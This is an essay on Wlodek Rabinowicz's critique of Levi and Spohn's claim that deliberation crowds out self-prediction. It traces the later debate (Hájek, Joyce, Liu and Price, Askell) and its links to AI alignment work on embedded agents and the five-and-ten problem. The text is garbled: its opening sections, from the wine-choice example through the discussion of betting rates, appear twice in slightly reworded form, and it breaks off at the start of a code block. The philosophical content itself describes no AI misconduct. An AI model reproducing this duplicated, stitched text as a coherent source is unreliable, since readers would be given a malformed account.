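# Wlodek Rabinowicz's Question About Self-Prediction in Writing on Embedded Agents and Decision Theory

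## Can a person predict a choice while making it? Rabinowicz against Levi and Spohn

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can assign probabilities to what she will decide while she is still deciding. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) uses the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose she has ordered white on most past evenings. A friend who knows this may reasonably think it 80 per cent likely that she will order white again. The dispute is over whether she can think so too before she has made up her mind.

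Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, held that a person should not predict a choice while making it, and summed up the view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had reached much the same view in the 1970s. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) and rejected the conclusion. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, later met a similar question about embedded agents. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can reason about itself. For instance, a program that can read its own code can try to predict its own output.

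Here, an option is one of the actions an agent is choosing between, and an act credence is the probability she assigns to taking an option she is considering. Her betting rate for a proposition is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the stake, which is the amount the bet pays if the proposition is true. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 200 for a price of 90, her rate is 0.45. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn she had performed, measured by probabilities conditional on the act. According to causal decision theory, she should choose the act that she expects to cause the best results.

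### The weak and strong theses

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong thesis in Levi's slogan. On the weak thesis, an agent in a situation of choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero" to her options. The diner cannot be sure that she will order white, but she may be 80 per cent confident of it. On the strong thesis, she "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them, so she cannot be 80 per cent confident either. Many decision theorists have held some version of the weak thesis, and Rabinowicz mostly does not dispute it. He argues against the strong thesis.

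The strong thesis covers only unconditional probabilities. The diner may still think that she would probably order red if the kitchen ran out of fish. But the thesis spreads well beyond her options, as Rabinowicz points out in a footnote. Let E be any event whose probability differs according to whether she does A. The probability calculus then gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

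and anyone who has the probabilities on the right has the one on the left. Say red wine gives the diner a headache half the time and white one time in ten. If she puts her chance of a headache tomorrow at 0.3, she has committed herself to a probability of (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5 for ordering red. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore deny her a probability for the headache as well.

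Levi allowed that people can predict their future choices, so the diner could have had her 80 per cent credence in the taxi. When the wine list arrives, she has the same evidence and remembers what she concluded from it, so it is puzzling that she should lose that credence. To make this easier to believe, Rabinowicz offers his opponents a "modular" reading, on which one part of the mind forms beliefs and another part chooses. The diner still has the prediction as a believer, but something blocks her access to it as a chooser. Howard Sobel, whose comment on the idea Rabinowicz prints, suspected that this was common sense in fashionable words. If you interrupt someone who is deliberating and ask what she is going to do, she can switch to wondering about it and find that she already had an opinion.

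### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both rely on the premise that the probability a person gives to a proposition is her betting rate for it. Rabinowicz grants the premise to see how much of their case it supports.

Spohn (1977) noticed something odd about bets on one's own acts. Suppose, using Rabinowicz's numbers in the restaurant example, that white is worth 4 units more to the diner than red, and someone offers her a bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15. She should take the bet and order red, because she nets 5 and gives up only 4 by forgoing white. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to payout is still two thirds, but she would net only 2, so she does better to refuse the bet and drink white. If she had a betting rate for red, that ratio would determine which bets she accepts, but her choice depends on whether the net gain exceeds 4. So she has no betting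 rate for red, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it either.

Rabinowicz replies that this works only if she is certain that she will order red once she has bet on it. If she has any doubt, her 10 units are at risk, and she may sensibly refuse the bet even though the net gain exceeds 4. Although the order is under her control, she can be sure that deciding to order red would bring her red and still be unsure whether she will make that decision after betting. Certainty of her own rationality would remove the doubt. But if she has that certainty and can work out which option is rational, she is already certain what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn would then be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one, which follows from it.

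Rabinowicz then rebuilds the argument for his opponents without the certainty. When no bet is on offer, the diner thinks she is unlikely to order red. Once someone offers her a bet on red at 15 for 10, she thinks she will probably take it and then order red to win. The offer has changed the probability it was meant to measure. But a betting rate is a standing disposition to accept bets if they are offered, so it cannot depend on whether one has been offered. Again, then, she has no betting rate for her options.

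This version is better, but it may prove too much. If the diner is offered a large enough bet today on her ordering red next Friday, her probability for that order changes in the same way. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict her own future choices, yet Levi expressly wanted to allow such predictions, and Spohn, after some hesitation, came to allow them too. Rabinowicz tries to fix this by supposing that the diner will forget the bet as soon as she has placed it. The bet then cannot tempt her on Friday, so her willingness to bet tracks her probability after all. This is artificial, but so is every measurement of belief by betting. An offer to bet on a horse race, for example, makes a sensible person wonder what the bookmaker knows, and theorists idealise that away. The fix also seems to give the result Levi would want. It rescues predictions of next Friday's order but not of tonight's,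 because a diner who bets and orders at the same moment has no time to forget the bet.

But if she bets and orders at the same moment, it is no longer obvious that she is making two choices.

### Levi's argument from combined choices

Levi treats them as one. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, Levi's argument begins with a form of the weak thesis, that an option is not available for an agent to choose if she is certain she will not take it. The other half is a proof that an agent who assigns probabilities to her options must assign zero to every inferior one.

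Let white be worth 10 to the diner and red 6, and offer her a bet on white that costs 5 and pays 5. She has four options. White is worth 10 with or without the bet, while red is worth 6 without the bet and 1 with it. No option is better than white with the bet, so she should be willing to take the bet at that price. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, which makes her probability for white 1 and her probability for red 0. Given Levi's starting point, red is then no longer something she can choose. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so people can choose only what the rules of rational choice already approve. Levi thought that these rules should sometimes forbid things an agent really could do. He therefore gave up the assumption that she has probabilities for her options.

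According to Rabinowicz, the proof shows that the diner is willing to order white and take the bet together. It does not follow that she is willing to take the bet by itself. If she has the slightest doubt that she will order white, a bet on which she can lose 5 and win nothing is a bad one. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would gladly swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who will not accelerate while unsure of swerving. How much the motorist values the whole manoeuvre does not show how much he would value either part alone. A betting rate for white should likewise reflect which bets on white the diner would take by themselves.

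### Belief without betting rates

Rabinowicz considers how a defender of the strong thesis could reply. If two choices that one person makes simultaneously are really one choice, nobody can consider a bet on a current option by itself, so no betting rate exists. If we insist that the choices are separate, the rebuilt argument applies again, because the offer shifts the probability and the diner has no time to forget the offer. Rabinowicz calls this reply "convincing as far as it goes", and he accepts that options have no ordinary betting rates.

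He draws a different conclusion from it. Probability measures strength of belief. Betting is one way people act on their beliefs, and when the offer of a bet disturbs the belief, betting is a poor way to measure it. Hájek makes the same point with sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would lie awake. Nobody would infer that he had no opinion before the bet, and I see no reason why choices should differ from sleep in this respect.

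## Can a person predict a choice while making it? Rabinowicz against Levi and Spohn

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is still deciding what to do can assign probabilities to what she will choose. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose she has ordered white on most past evenings. A friend who knows this may reasonably think it 80 per cent likely that she will order white tonight. The dispute is over whether she can think so too before she has made up her mind.

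Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, held that a person should not predict a choice while making it, and summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had reached much the same view in the 1970s. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) and rejected their conclusion. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have faced a similar question about embedded agents. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can reason about itself. For example, a program that can read its own code can try to predict its own output.

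An option here is one of the actions an agent is now choosing among, and an act credence is the probability she gives to taking an option she is considering. Her betting rate for a proposition is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the stake, which is the amount the bet pays if she wins. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200, her rate is 0.45. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed, measured by probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act that she expects to cause the best results.

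### The weak and strong theses

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Levi's slogan. On the weak thesis, an agent in a situation of choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero" to her options. The diner cannot be sure that she will order white, but she may be 80 per cent confident of it. On the strong thesis, she "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them, which rules out even the 80 per cent. Many decision theorists have held some version of the weak thesis, and Rabinowicz argues mainly against the strong one.

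The strong thesis covers only unconditional probabilities. The diner may still think that she would probably order red if the kitchen ran out of fish. But the thesis spreads well beyond her options, as Rabinowicz points out in a footnote. Let E be any event whose probability differs according to whether she does A. The probability calculus then gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

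and anyone who has the probabilities on the right has the one on the left. Say red wine gives the diner a headache half the time and white one time in ten. If she puts her chance of a headache tomorrow at 0.3, she has committed herself to a probability of (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5 for ordering red. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore deny her a probability for the headache as well.

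Levi allowed that people can predict their future choices, so the diner could have had her act credence of 80 per cent in the taxi. It is puzzling that this credence should vanish when the wine list arrives, since she has the same evidence and remembers what she concluded from it. To make this easier to believe, Rabinowicz offers his opponents a "modular" reading, on which one part of the mind forms beliefs and another part chooses. The diner still has the prediction as a believer, but she can't access it as a chooser. In a comment that Rabinowicz prints, Howard Sobel suspected that this idea was common sense in fashionable words. If you interrupt someone in mid-deliberation and ask what she is going to do, she can switch to wondering about it and find that she already had an opinion.

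### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both assume that the probability a person gives to a proposition is her betting rate for it. Rabinowicz grants this assumption to see how well it supports their arguments.

Spohn (1977) noticed that whether someone should accept a bet on her own act depends on the net gain from winning, not on the ratio of price to payout. Suppose white is worth 4 units more to the diner than red, and someone offers her a bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15. (The numbers are from Rabinowicz, but the restaurant example is not.) If she buys the bet and orders red, she nets 5, which is more than the 4 she gives up by forgoing white, so she should take the bet. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio is still two thirds, but she would net only 2, so she does better to refuse the bet and order white. If she had a betting rate for red, the ratio would determine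 which bets she accepts. It doesn't, so she has no betting rate for red, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it either.

Rabinowicz replies that this works only if she is certain that she will order red once she has bet on it. If she has any doubt, her 10 units are at risk, and she may sensibly refuse the bet even though the net gain exceeds 4. Her control over the order does not remove the doubt, because she can be sure that a decision to order red would bring her red and still be unsure whether she will make that decision after betting. Certainty of her own rationality would remove it. But if she is certain that she will act rationally, and can work out which option is rational, she is already certain what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn would then be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one, which follows from it.

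Rabinowicz then rebuilds the argument on his opponents' behalf, without assuming certainty. When no bet is on offer, the diner thinks it unlikely that she will order red. Once someone offers her a bet on red at 15 for 10, she thinks it likely that she will take the bet and then order red to win it. The offer has changed the probability it was supposed to measure. But a betting rate is a standing disposition to accept bets if they are offered, and it cannot depend on whether one has been offered. So, again, she has no betting rate for her options.

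This version is better, but it may prove too much. If the diner is offered a large enough bet today on her ordering red next Friday, her probability for that order moves in the same way. The same reasoning would then imply that people cannot predict their own future choices, though Levi expressly wanted to permit such predictions and Spohn came to permit them in later work. Rabinowicz tries to avoid this result by supposing that the diner will forget the bet as soon as she has placed it. The bet then cannot tempt her on Friday, so her willingness to bet tracks her probability after all. This supposition is artificial, but so is every measurement of belief by betting. An offer on a horse race also makes a sensible person wonder what the bookmaker knows, and theorists idealise that away. The supposition even seems to draw the line where Levi would want it, since it rescues predictions of next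 Friday's order but not of tonight's. If she bets and orders at the same moment, she has no time to forget the bet, though it is then no longer obvious that she is making two choices.

### Levi's argument from combined choices

Levi treats the weak and strong theses as one. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, Levi's argument begins with a form of the weak thesis, that if an agent is certain she will not do something, it is not available for her to choose. Levi then adds a proof that an agent who assigns probabilities to her options must assign zero to every inferior one.

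Suppose white is worth 10 to the diner and red is worth 6, and she is offered a bet on white that costs 5 and pays 5, so that she cannot profit from it. White is worth 10 with or without the bet, while red is worth 6 without the bet and 1 with it. Since no option is better than white with the bet, she should be willing to pay the full stake. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, which makes her probability 1 for white and 0 for red. Given Levi's starting point, red is then no longer something she can choose. The same reasoning applies to every choice, and it leaves people with only the options that the rules of rational choice already approve. Levi thought that such rules should sometimes forbid things that an agent really could do, so he gave up the assumption that had led to this result, which was that she had probabilities for her options.

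According to Rabinowicz, the proof shows that the diner is willing to order white and take the bet together. It does not follow that she is willing to take the bet by itself. If she has the slightest doubt that she will order white, a bet on which she can lose 5 and win nothing is a bad one. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who would gladly swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who will not accelerate while unsure of swerving. A betting rate for white should record what bet on white she would take by itself.

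### Belief without betting rates

Rabinowicz considers a reply that a defender of the strong thesis could give. If two choices that one person makes simultaneously are really one choice, nobody can consider a bet on a current option by itself, so no betting rate exists. If we treat them as separate choices, the rebuilt argument applies again, because the offer shifts the probability and the diner has no time to forget the offer. Rabinowicz calls this reply "convincing as far as it goes" and accepts that options have no ordinary betting rates.

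He draws a different conclusion from it. Probability measures strength of belief, and betting is one of the ways people act on their beliefs. When the offer of a bet disturbs the belief, betting is a poor way to measure it. Hájek makes the same point with sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he imagines he would still be awake at five in the morning. Nobody would infer from this that he had no opinion before the bet.

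Rabinowicz does find one betting arrangement that would leave the belief alone. The diner commits herself to a bet on A with price C and stake S, but the other party will decide whether she buys or sells it, and she has no idea which it will be. Buying is worth P(A)S − C to her and selling is worth C − P(A)S, so one of them is an expected loss unless both are zero. If she judges the commitment by the worse of the two, she accepts it only when C/S = P(A), and the price she accepts reveals her act credence. Because of her ignorance, the commitment gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that she would refuse the commitment under other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's. The arrangement therefore ties act credences to betting in principle but doesn't offer a practical way to measure them.

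### Are act credences any use?

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't use bets, and he told Rabinowicz that it is what makes the strong thesis so plausible. Spohn argues that an agent picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Act credences play no part in her choice, so there is no sense in attributing them to her.

Rabinowicz has three answers. First, a probability for one's own choice can be useless without being harmful. The diner arrived with a well-founded probability of 80 per cent, and starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against it, so he sees no reason for her to discard it or screen it off unless it would spoil her deliberation. Second, the probability might be useful, because someone who finds an option unattractive and thinks she is very unlikely to take it can spend less time considering it. Third, deliberation takes time. As an agent leans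 towards an act, her probability for it rises, which can change how good the act looks and so change the leaning. In the Death in Damascus problem, this feedback keeps her from settling on an act.

Spohn objected privately that saving time and explaining feedback belong to a theory of how people deliberate, which he thought entirely different from decision theory. The objection is fair on those two points, but it does not address why a harmless and well-supported belief should disappear, which is the stronger part of Rabinowicz's case. Rabinowicz himself says only that his answers, taken together, give good grounds to question the strong thesis.

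### Levi's reply

Levi (2007) replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He first corrected the weak thesis, which he thought trivially false as stated. The diner is certain that she will order one wine or the other, which is already a probability of one about her choice. An event with probability zero can also be possible. In Levi's version, she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that her full beliefs do not rule it out.

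Levi replied to the objection about combinations that an agent is sure to carry out any option she chooses. White with the bet is one of the diner's four options, so on this view she can have no doubt about whether the order will follow the bet. A bet "on its own" makes sense only for someone who is not deliberating, and Levi accepted that such a person could have probabilities. But his reply depends on the assumption that the bet and the order make up a single choice. The diner in the objection is sure that her choices take effect but unsure which wine she will choose.

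Levi is less persuasive on ties. Rabinowicz pointed out that if red and white are equally good, the same proof gives each a betting rate of 1, which is incoherent. Levi answered that no rational agent would pay the full stake for bets on both, and that a tie does not determine the highest price she should pay for either. But in Rabinowicz's objection she may take only one of the two bets, and Levi does not explain why the same reasoning determines the price when white is slightly better but not when the wines are equally good.

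His main worry was still that rules of choice would never exclude anything. If act credences are betting rates, the agent must be certain that she will choose an option the rules permit, and then she has no other options. Levi called this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". Hájek disputes that she must be certain, because a rational person can have modest doubts about her own rationality. Even someone who is sure that she will choose well may not yet know which choice that is, since she is deliberating in order to find out.

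By this point the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Levi did not say that act credences are incoherent. He wrote that a deliberating agent may have them, but that they are a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect, because she cannot use them to calculate the expected value of her options. Rabinowicz had already agreed that they are not betting rates. The remaining disagreement is largely about what probabilities are for. Levi thought they are worth having because they help people evaluate acts, whereas Rabinowicz thought it was enough for them to record how strongly someone believes something.

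They also disagreed about what follows if an agent's probabilities for her own choices are ruled out. This seems to threaten evidential decision theory, since the usual definition of a probability conditional on an act divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz answers that an agent can have the conditional probability without the unconditional one. He is less sure about results in game theory that give each player a probability for every combination of moves, including her own. Levi expected the consequences to be greater. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast, and the evidential and causal theories usually give opposite advice. The problem specifies how likely each choice is, given the forecast. Levi argued that to get advice that differs from the causal theory's, she needs the reverse, the probability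 of each forecast given her choice. She can work that out only if she also has an unconditional probability for the forecast, and that fixes a probability for her own choice, just as the headache did for the diner. If that probability is ruled out, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and the best-known conflict between the two theories disappears.

### Where philosophers stand

Philosophers still disagree. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, denies that causal decision theory forces agents to predict their own acts, but holds that they need beliefs about their decisions in order to act deliberately, and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. Hájek argues that the diner often has better evidence about her choice than her friend has. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), replies that wine is too easy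 a case. Someone who keeps 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions should not treat that figure, when deciding whether to train for a marathon, as she would treat a 30 per cent chance of winning a place by lottery, because the training is up to her. She can use the figure to judge how hard training will be and plan for that. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction And Decision*, goes further and defends certainty, arguing that a person who trusts her best friend's confident forecast of a momentous decision may be sure how she will decide and still have to make the decision. That conflicts with the weak thesis, although Hieronymi is attacking the Kantian idea of separate practical and theoretical standpoints, not Levi's argument about bets. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, suspect that much of the disagreement is over words such as "belief" and "credence".

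## Where alignment researchers have met the debate

In May 2015, Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek spoke at "Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI", a conference in Cambridge, alongside researchers studying how an AI system should reason about its own decisions. The conference is the clearest documented contact between the philosophical debate and AI alignment, but its influence on later alignment papers is much harder to find.

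### The 2015 conference and its successors

The Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price organised the conference with two research groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, studies threats to human survival. Ahmed wrote in his announcement, *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, that the conference would focus on agents that can predict a decision while they are still making it. MIRI funded the event, and the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association contributed money for graduate bursaries.

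According to CSER's notice, *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*, speakers from philosophy and computer science would discuss agents whose confidence about the outcome of a decision affects how they deliberate. Rabinowicz had given this kind of feedback as one reason for allowing act credences, so his question was closely related to the workshop's main topic.

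MIRI (2015) listed twenty confirmed speakers in speaking order, with Rabinowicz fourth. Besides Joyce and Hájek, the list included Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire from MIRI, Stuart Armstrong from Oxford and Vladimir Slepnev from Google. It doesn't give talk titles, and neither the title nor the text of Rabinowicz's talk seems to be publicly available, so it is unclear whether he returned to the argument of his 2002 paper.

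In a summary after the event, MIRI listed six talks that bore directly on its technical agenda. Soares spoke on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Slepnev presented decision-making models that use logical counterfactuals, and LaVictoire spoke on decision theory and the logic of provability. Fallenstein discussed how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and Armstrong discussed anthropic decision theory, which deals with agents who are unsure which observer they are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a public lecture on the long-term future of AI. MIRI did not include the talks by Rabinowicz, Joyce or Hájek. This omission is weak evidence about what its researchers thought of those talks, because MIRI was listing work related to its agenda and five of the six speakers it listed already had ties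 to it.

The conference is easier to trace in the philosophy literature. Hájek thanks its audience in the first footnote of his 2016 paper. It was one of eight audiences to which he had presented the material. He also thanks Levi, Price and another of the speakers, Kenny Easwaran, by name, but none of the alignment researchers.

The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), CSER and another Cambridge research centre then planned a series of workshops with a broader purpose. The first, MCMP's *Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), was meant to apply decision theory to the safe and beneficial development of AI. The organisers wanted to build a community and identify useful research programmes, and did not mention self-prediction in their statement of aims. CSER also helped to fund another Cambridge workshop, on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty.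 Self-prediction did come up there, when Price and Yang Liu defended part of Levi's slogan.

### Liu and Price's defence of Levi's slogan

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), the published version of that talk, begins with an objection that Rabinowicz and Hájek share, that the diner's credence should not vanish just because she starts to deliberate. Liu and Price answer that credences often lapse while people are revising them. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking about it. A constable who reported that afternoon that she was 75 per cent confident would mislead us, because she has suspended that opinion and not yet formed another. Liu and Price think deliberation is also a way of revising an opinion, in this case about what one will do.

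Unlike Marple, though, the diner has no new evidence. Liu and Price acknowledge the difference and explain it by what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, they say the same about action. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. The second question repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding. If she asks about tomorrow's toast, he can make a forecast from his past behaviour. So deciding crowds out forecasts from evidence, but only about the present choice. The guest may still have a credence about today's toast if it comes from having partly made up his mind.

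In their companion paper on Ramsey and Joyce, Liu and Price count Rabinowicz as an opponent but partly agree with him about bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey defined a person's credences by the gambles she would choose. A bet on her present choice only adds a reward for choosing one way, so his method gives her no act credence. Liu and Price agree with Rabinowicz that a broader model could still include an act credence. They suspect that he wanted to make the stronger claim that such a model would be more realistic.

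Liu and Price also use transparency to repair one of Joyce's arguments. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, because her beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, yet people can have evidence beforehand about how the coin will fall. Self-fulfilment alone therefore doesn't explain why the agent may ignore her evidence. On their account, she may ignore it because she is now making the choice rather than trying to predict it.

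The two papers cite no alignment research and use AI only as a source of examples. In one example, a phone assistant could forecast its owner's choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings while he was still deliberating. If the owner and the phone together counted as one agent, that agent would have act credences. Liu and Price reply that the phone is not part of the agent, in Moran's sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. They also imagine two machines that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin and can consider evidence about the toss while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and it cannot think about the result until the processor has landed. Whether an agent can predict itself while choosing may therefore depend partly on how it was built.

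Transparency explains well why the guest doesn't consult his breakfast record when he decides about toast. It is a weaker reply to Rabinowicz, who asked whether the earlier belief could survive, not whether it should guide the choice. Liu and Price concede much of what Rabinowicz wanted, since they allow that a person may keep a record of her earlier credence and go on calling it a credence if she wants.

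### Askell's weaker claim

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, discussed the debate in a 2019 post on her website, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* She contrasts the views of Spohn and Levi with those of Joyce and Hájek, and refers to Liu and Price, but doesn't mention Rabinowicz. The post is about agents in general, and Askell doesn't apply it to AI.

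She proposes that deliberation limits prediction. If an agent is free to choose, his choices can't always be predicted, even with full information about him and his situation, and even if he doesn't choose at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's slogan because it allows many accurate predictions of one's own choices, but stronger in that it also applies to other people's predictions.

Her example is a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy, and a rebellious test subject called Bob. If someone tells Bob there is a 50 per cent or higher chance that he will do something, he won't do it, and if they give a lower chance, he will. The machine predicts him well as long as he doesn't see the prediction. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do if they show him its answer. Any probability it gives will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

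Askell sets out three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- **Prediction:** some process always predicts the outcome of any process accurately.
- **Rebellion:** some process, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can successfully run the second process with the first as a part of it.

She compares the case with two familiar paradoxes. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The usual proof that nobody can write one feeds its answer to a second program that does the opposite, and people conclude that the predictor doesn't exist. In the grandfather paradox, they usually reject the rebellion instead, and conclude that a time traveller could not kill his own grandfather. Few people reject co-implementation, because there is often no independent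 reason why the two processes could not be combined. It would be odd if the machine broke down every time the researchers tried the experiment.

Bob could also be his own prediction machine. Askell thinks it is then more plausible to deny that he can rebel, since he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting. That answer is much less convincing when someone else makes the prediction. She is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict people like Bob, and she doesn't find this very worrying. It wouldn't be very surprising if predictions often failed when they affect the outcome they are about.

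The example also gives her a reply to Joyce, who says that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do this, so I should". Joyce points out that an act's probability does not appear in the formula for its expected value,

Exp(A) = Σ P(S || A) u(o[A, S])

which multiplies the probability of each state S, given that the agent does A, by the utility of the outcome, and adds the results. Askell replies that Bob may enjoy defying predictions, including his own, and that it is then reasonable for him to take them into account. Suppose he likes tea and coffee equally but gets some extra pleasure from proving himself wrong. If he thinks he will probably have tea, coffee becomes the better choice. Once he expects to choose coffee, tea looks better again. The probability of the act still isn't a separate term in Joyce's formula, but it now affects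 the utilities.

This is a good answer to Joyce's "always", but it doesn't support the strong thesis, because Bob can have a credence about what he will drink even if that credence is bound to be inaccurate.

### What alignment papers cite

Later alignment papers deal with closely related problems but cite little of the debate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses what goes wrong when an agent knows its own behaviour, but cites nothing by Rabinowicz, Levi, Spohn, Joyce or Hájek.

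*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) has none of the same five names in its references, although one of its examples has much the same structure as Askell's. An artificial agent can take a sure payoff of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure payoff and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent knew everything that follows logically from its situation, it would know what each option was worth and which one it was going to choose, and it would then do better to choose the other. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer conclude that no agent can meet the standard theory's requirements in this case. They also write that, to their knowledge, decision theorists have no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that problems like Newcomb's require. Levi's objection to Newcomb's problem was about those probabilities, so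 his work would have been relevant.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, come closer to the debate. Under their theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. Their references include the 1977 paper in which Spohn defended the strong thesis and three works by Joyce, but nothing by Rabinowicz, Levi or Hájek. They note in an aside that it may be hard to construct consistent starting probabilities for an agent who has beliefs about her own actions. They cite as a possible solution Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratification, which requires a choice to look best even on the assumption that one has made it.

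Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a later proposal by Joyce for Death in Damascus. In their version, Death has predicted where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under Joyce's procedure, she ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay in Damascus, because at that point the money she saves by staying exactly offsets the slightly higher chance that Death is there. They object to the choices this procedure leads to, but in that discussion they do not object to her having credences about her own acts while she deliberates, which is the point that Levi and Rabinowicz disputed.

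Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has a less direct link to the debate. Its references include Price's *Against Causal Decision Theory* and a 2012 paper by Spohn. According to Liu and Price, Price's defence of evidential decision theory relies on the fact that an agent's predictions of her own acts are unstable while she deliberates.

These reference lists cannot show that alignment researchers have ignored Rabinowicz altogether. Much of the field's discussion takes place on internet forums, and Demski and Garrabrant alone cite ten posts from one of them, LessWrong. Researchers could easily have discussed his paper informally without the discussion appearing in a bibliography.

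Researchers can also reach similar conclusions independently. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can write a simple algorithm that proves a highly intelligent AI system safe. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out. If a simple safety algorithm existed, the system could run it on itself and know the result in advance.

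Their assumption is close to the weak thesis, but it concerns predictions a system makes before it starts to deliberate. They reject anything like the strong thesis, arguing that a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. This is roughly Rabinowicz's position, but they cite none of the philosophers in the debate. Their argument also proves less than they want. A system could accept a proof that it will never do certain harmful things and still have a decision to make, because the proof would not show which of the remaining options it will choose.

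## Agents that are certain what they will do: the five-and-ten problem

According to the weak thesis, someone who is deliberating is never certain which option she will take. That is plausible for a diner choosing a wine, but less so for a computer program that can read its own code. The output of a deterministic program follows logically from its code, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. So, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal reasoner that knows its own code should know what it is going to do. A real machine can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, but it might still work out what it will do.

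### Dividing by zero

An agent that knows what it will do has trouble evaluating the alternatives. Under evidential decision theory, it evaluates an act A by the probability of each result B given A. The usual definition of that probability is

P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) and P(B & A) are both 0. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Rabinowicz briefly considered a way round this while discussing whether evidential decision theory could survive the strong thesis. He suggested that an agent might have a probability for B given A even if she gives A a probability of zero. The formula would then apply only to acts with a probability above zero. But this doesn't ensure that the agent's conditional probabilities are reasonable. An agent that is sure it will take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill could also be certain that it would end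 up with nothing if it took the $10, without violating Rabinowicz's condition. He was asking only whether such probabilities could be consistent, but an agent that has to choose also needs them to be reasonable.

Levi's point that an event with probability zero can still be possible doesn't help here either. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is logically possible that it won't. If an agent has proved that it will leave the $10, however, the proof completely rules out taking it.

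### How an agent can prove its way to $5

The choice between the two bills is the five-and-ten problem. The agent cares only about money, so it should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple universe and an agent that gets this wrong:

```
Universe:
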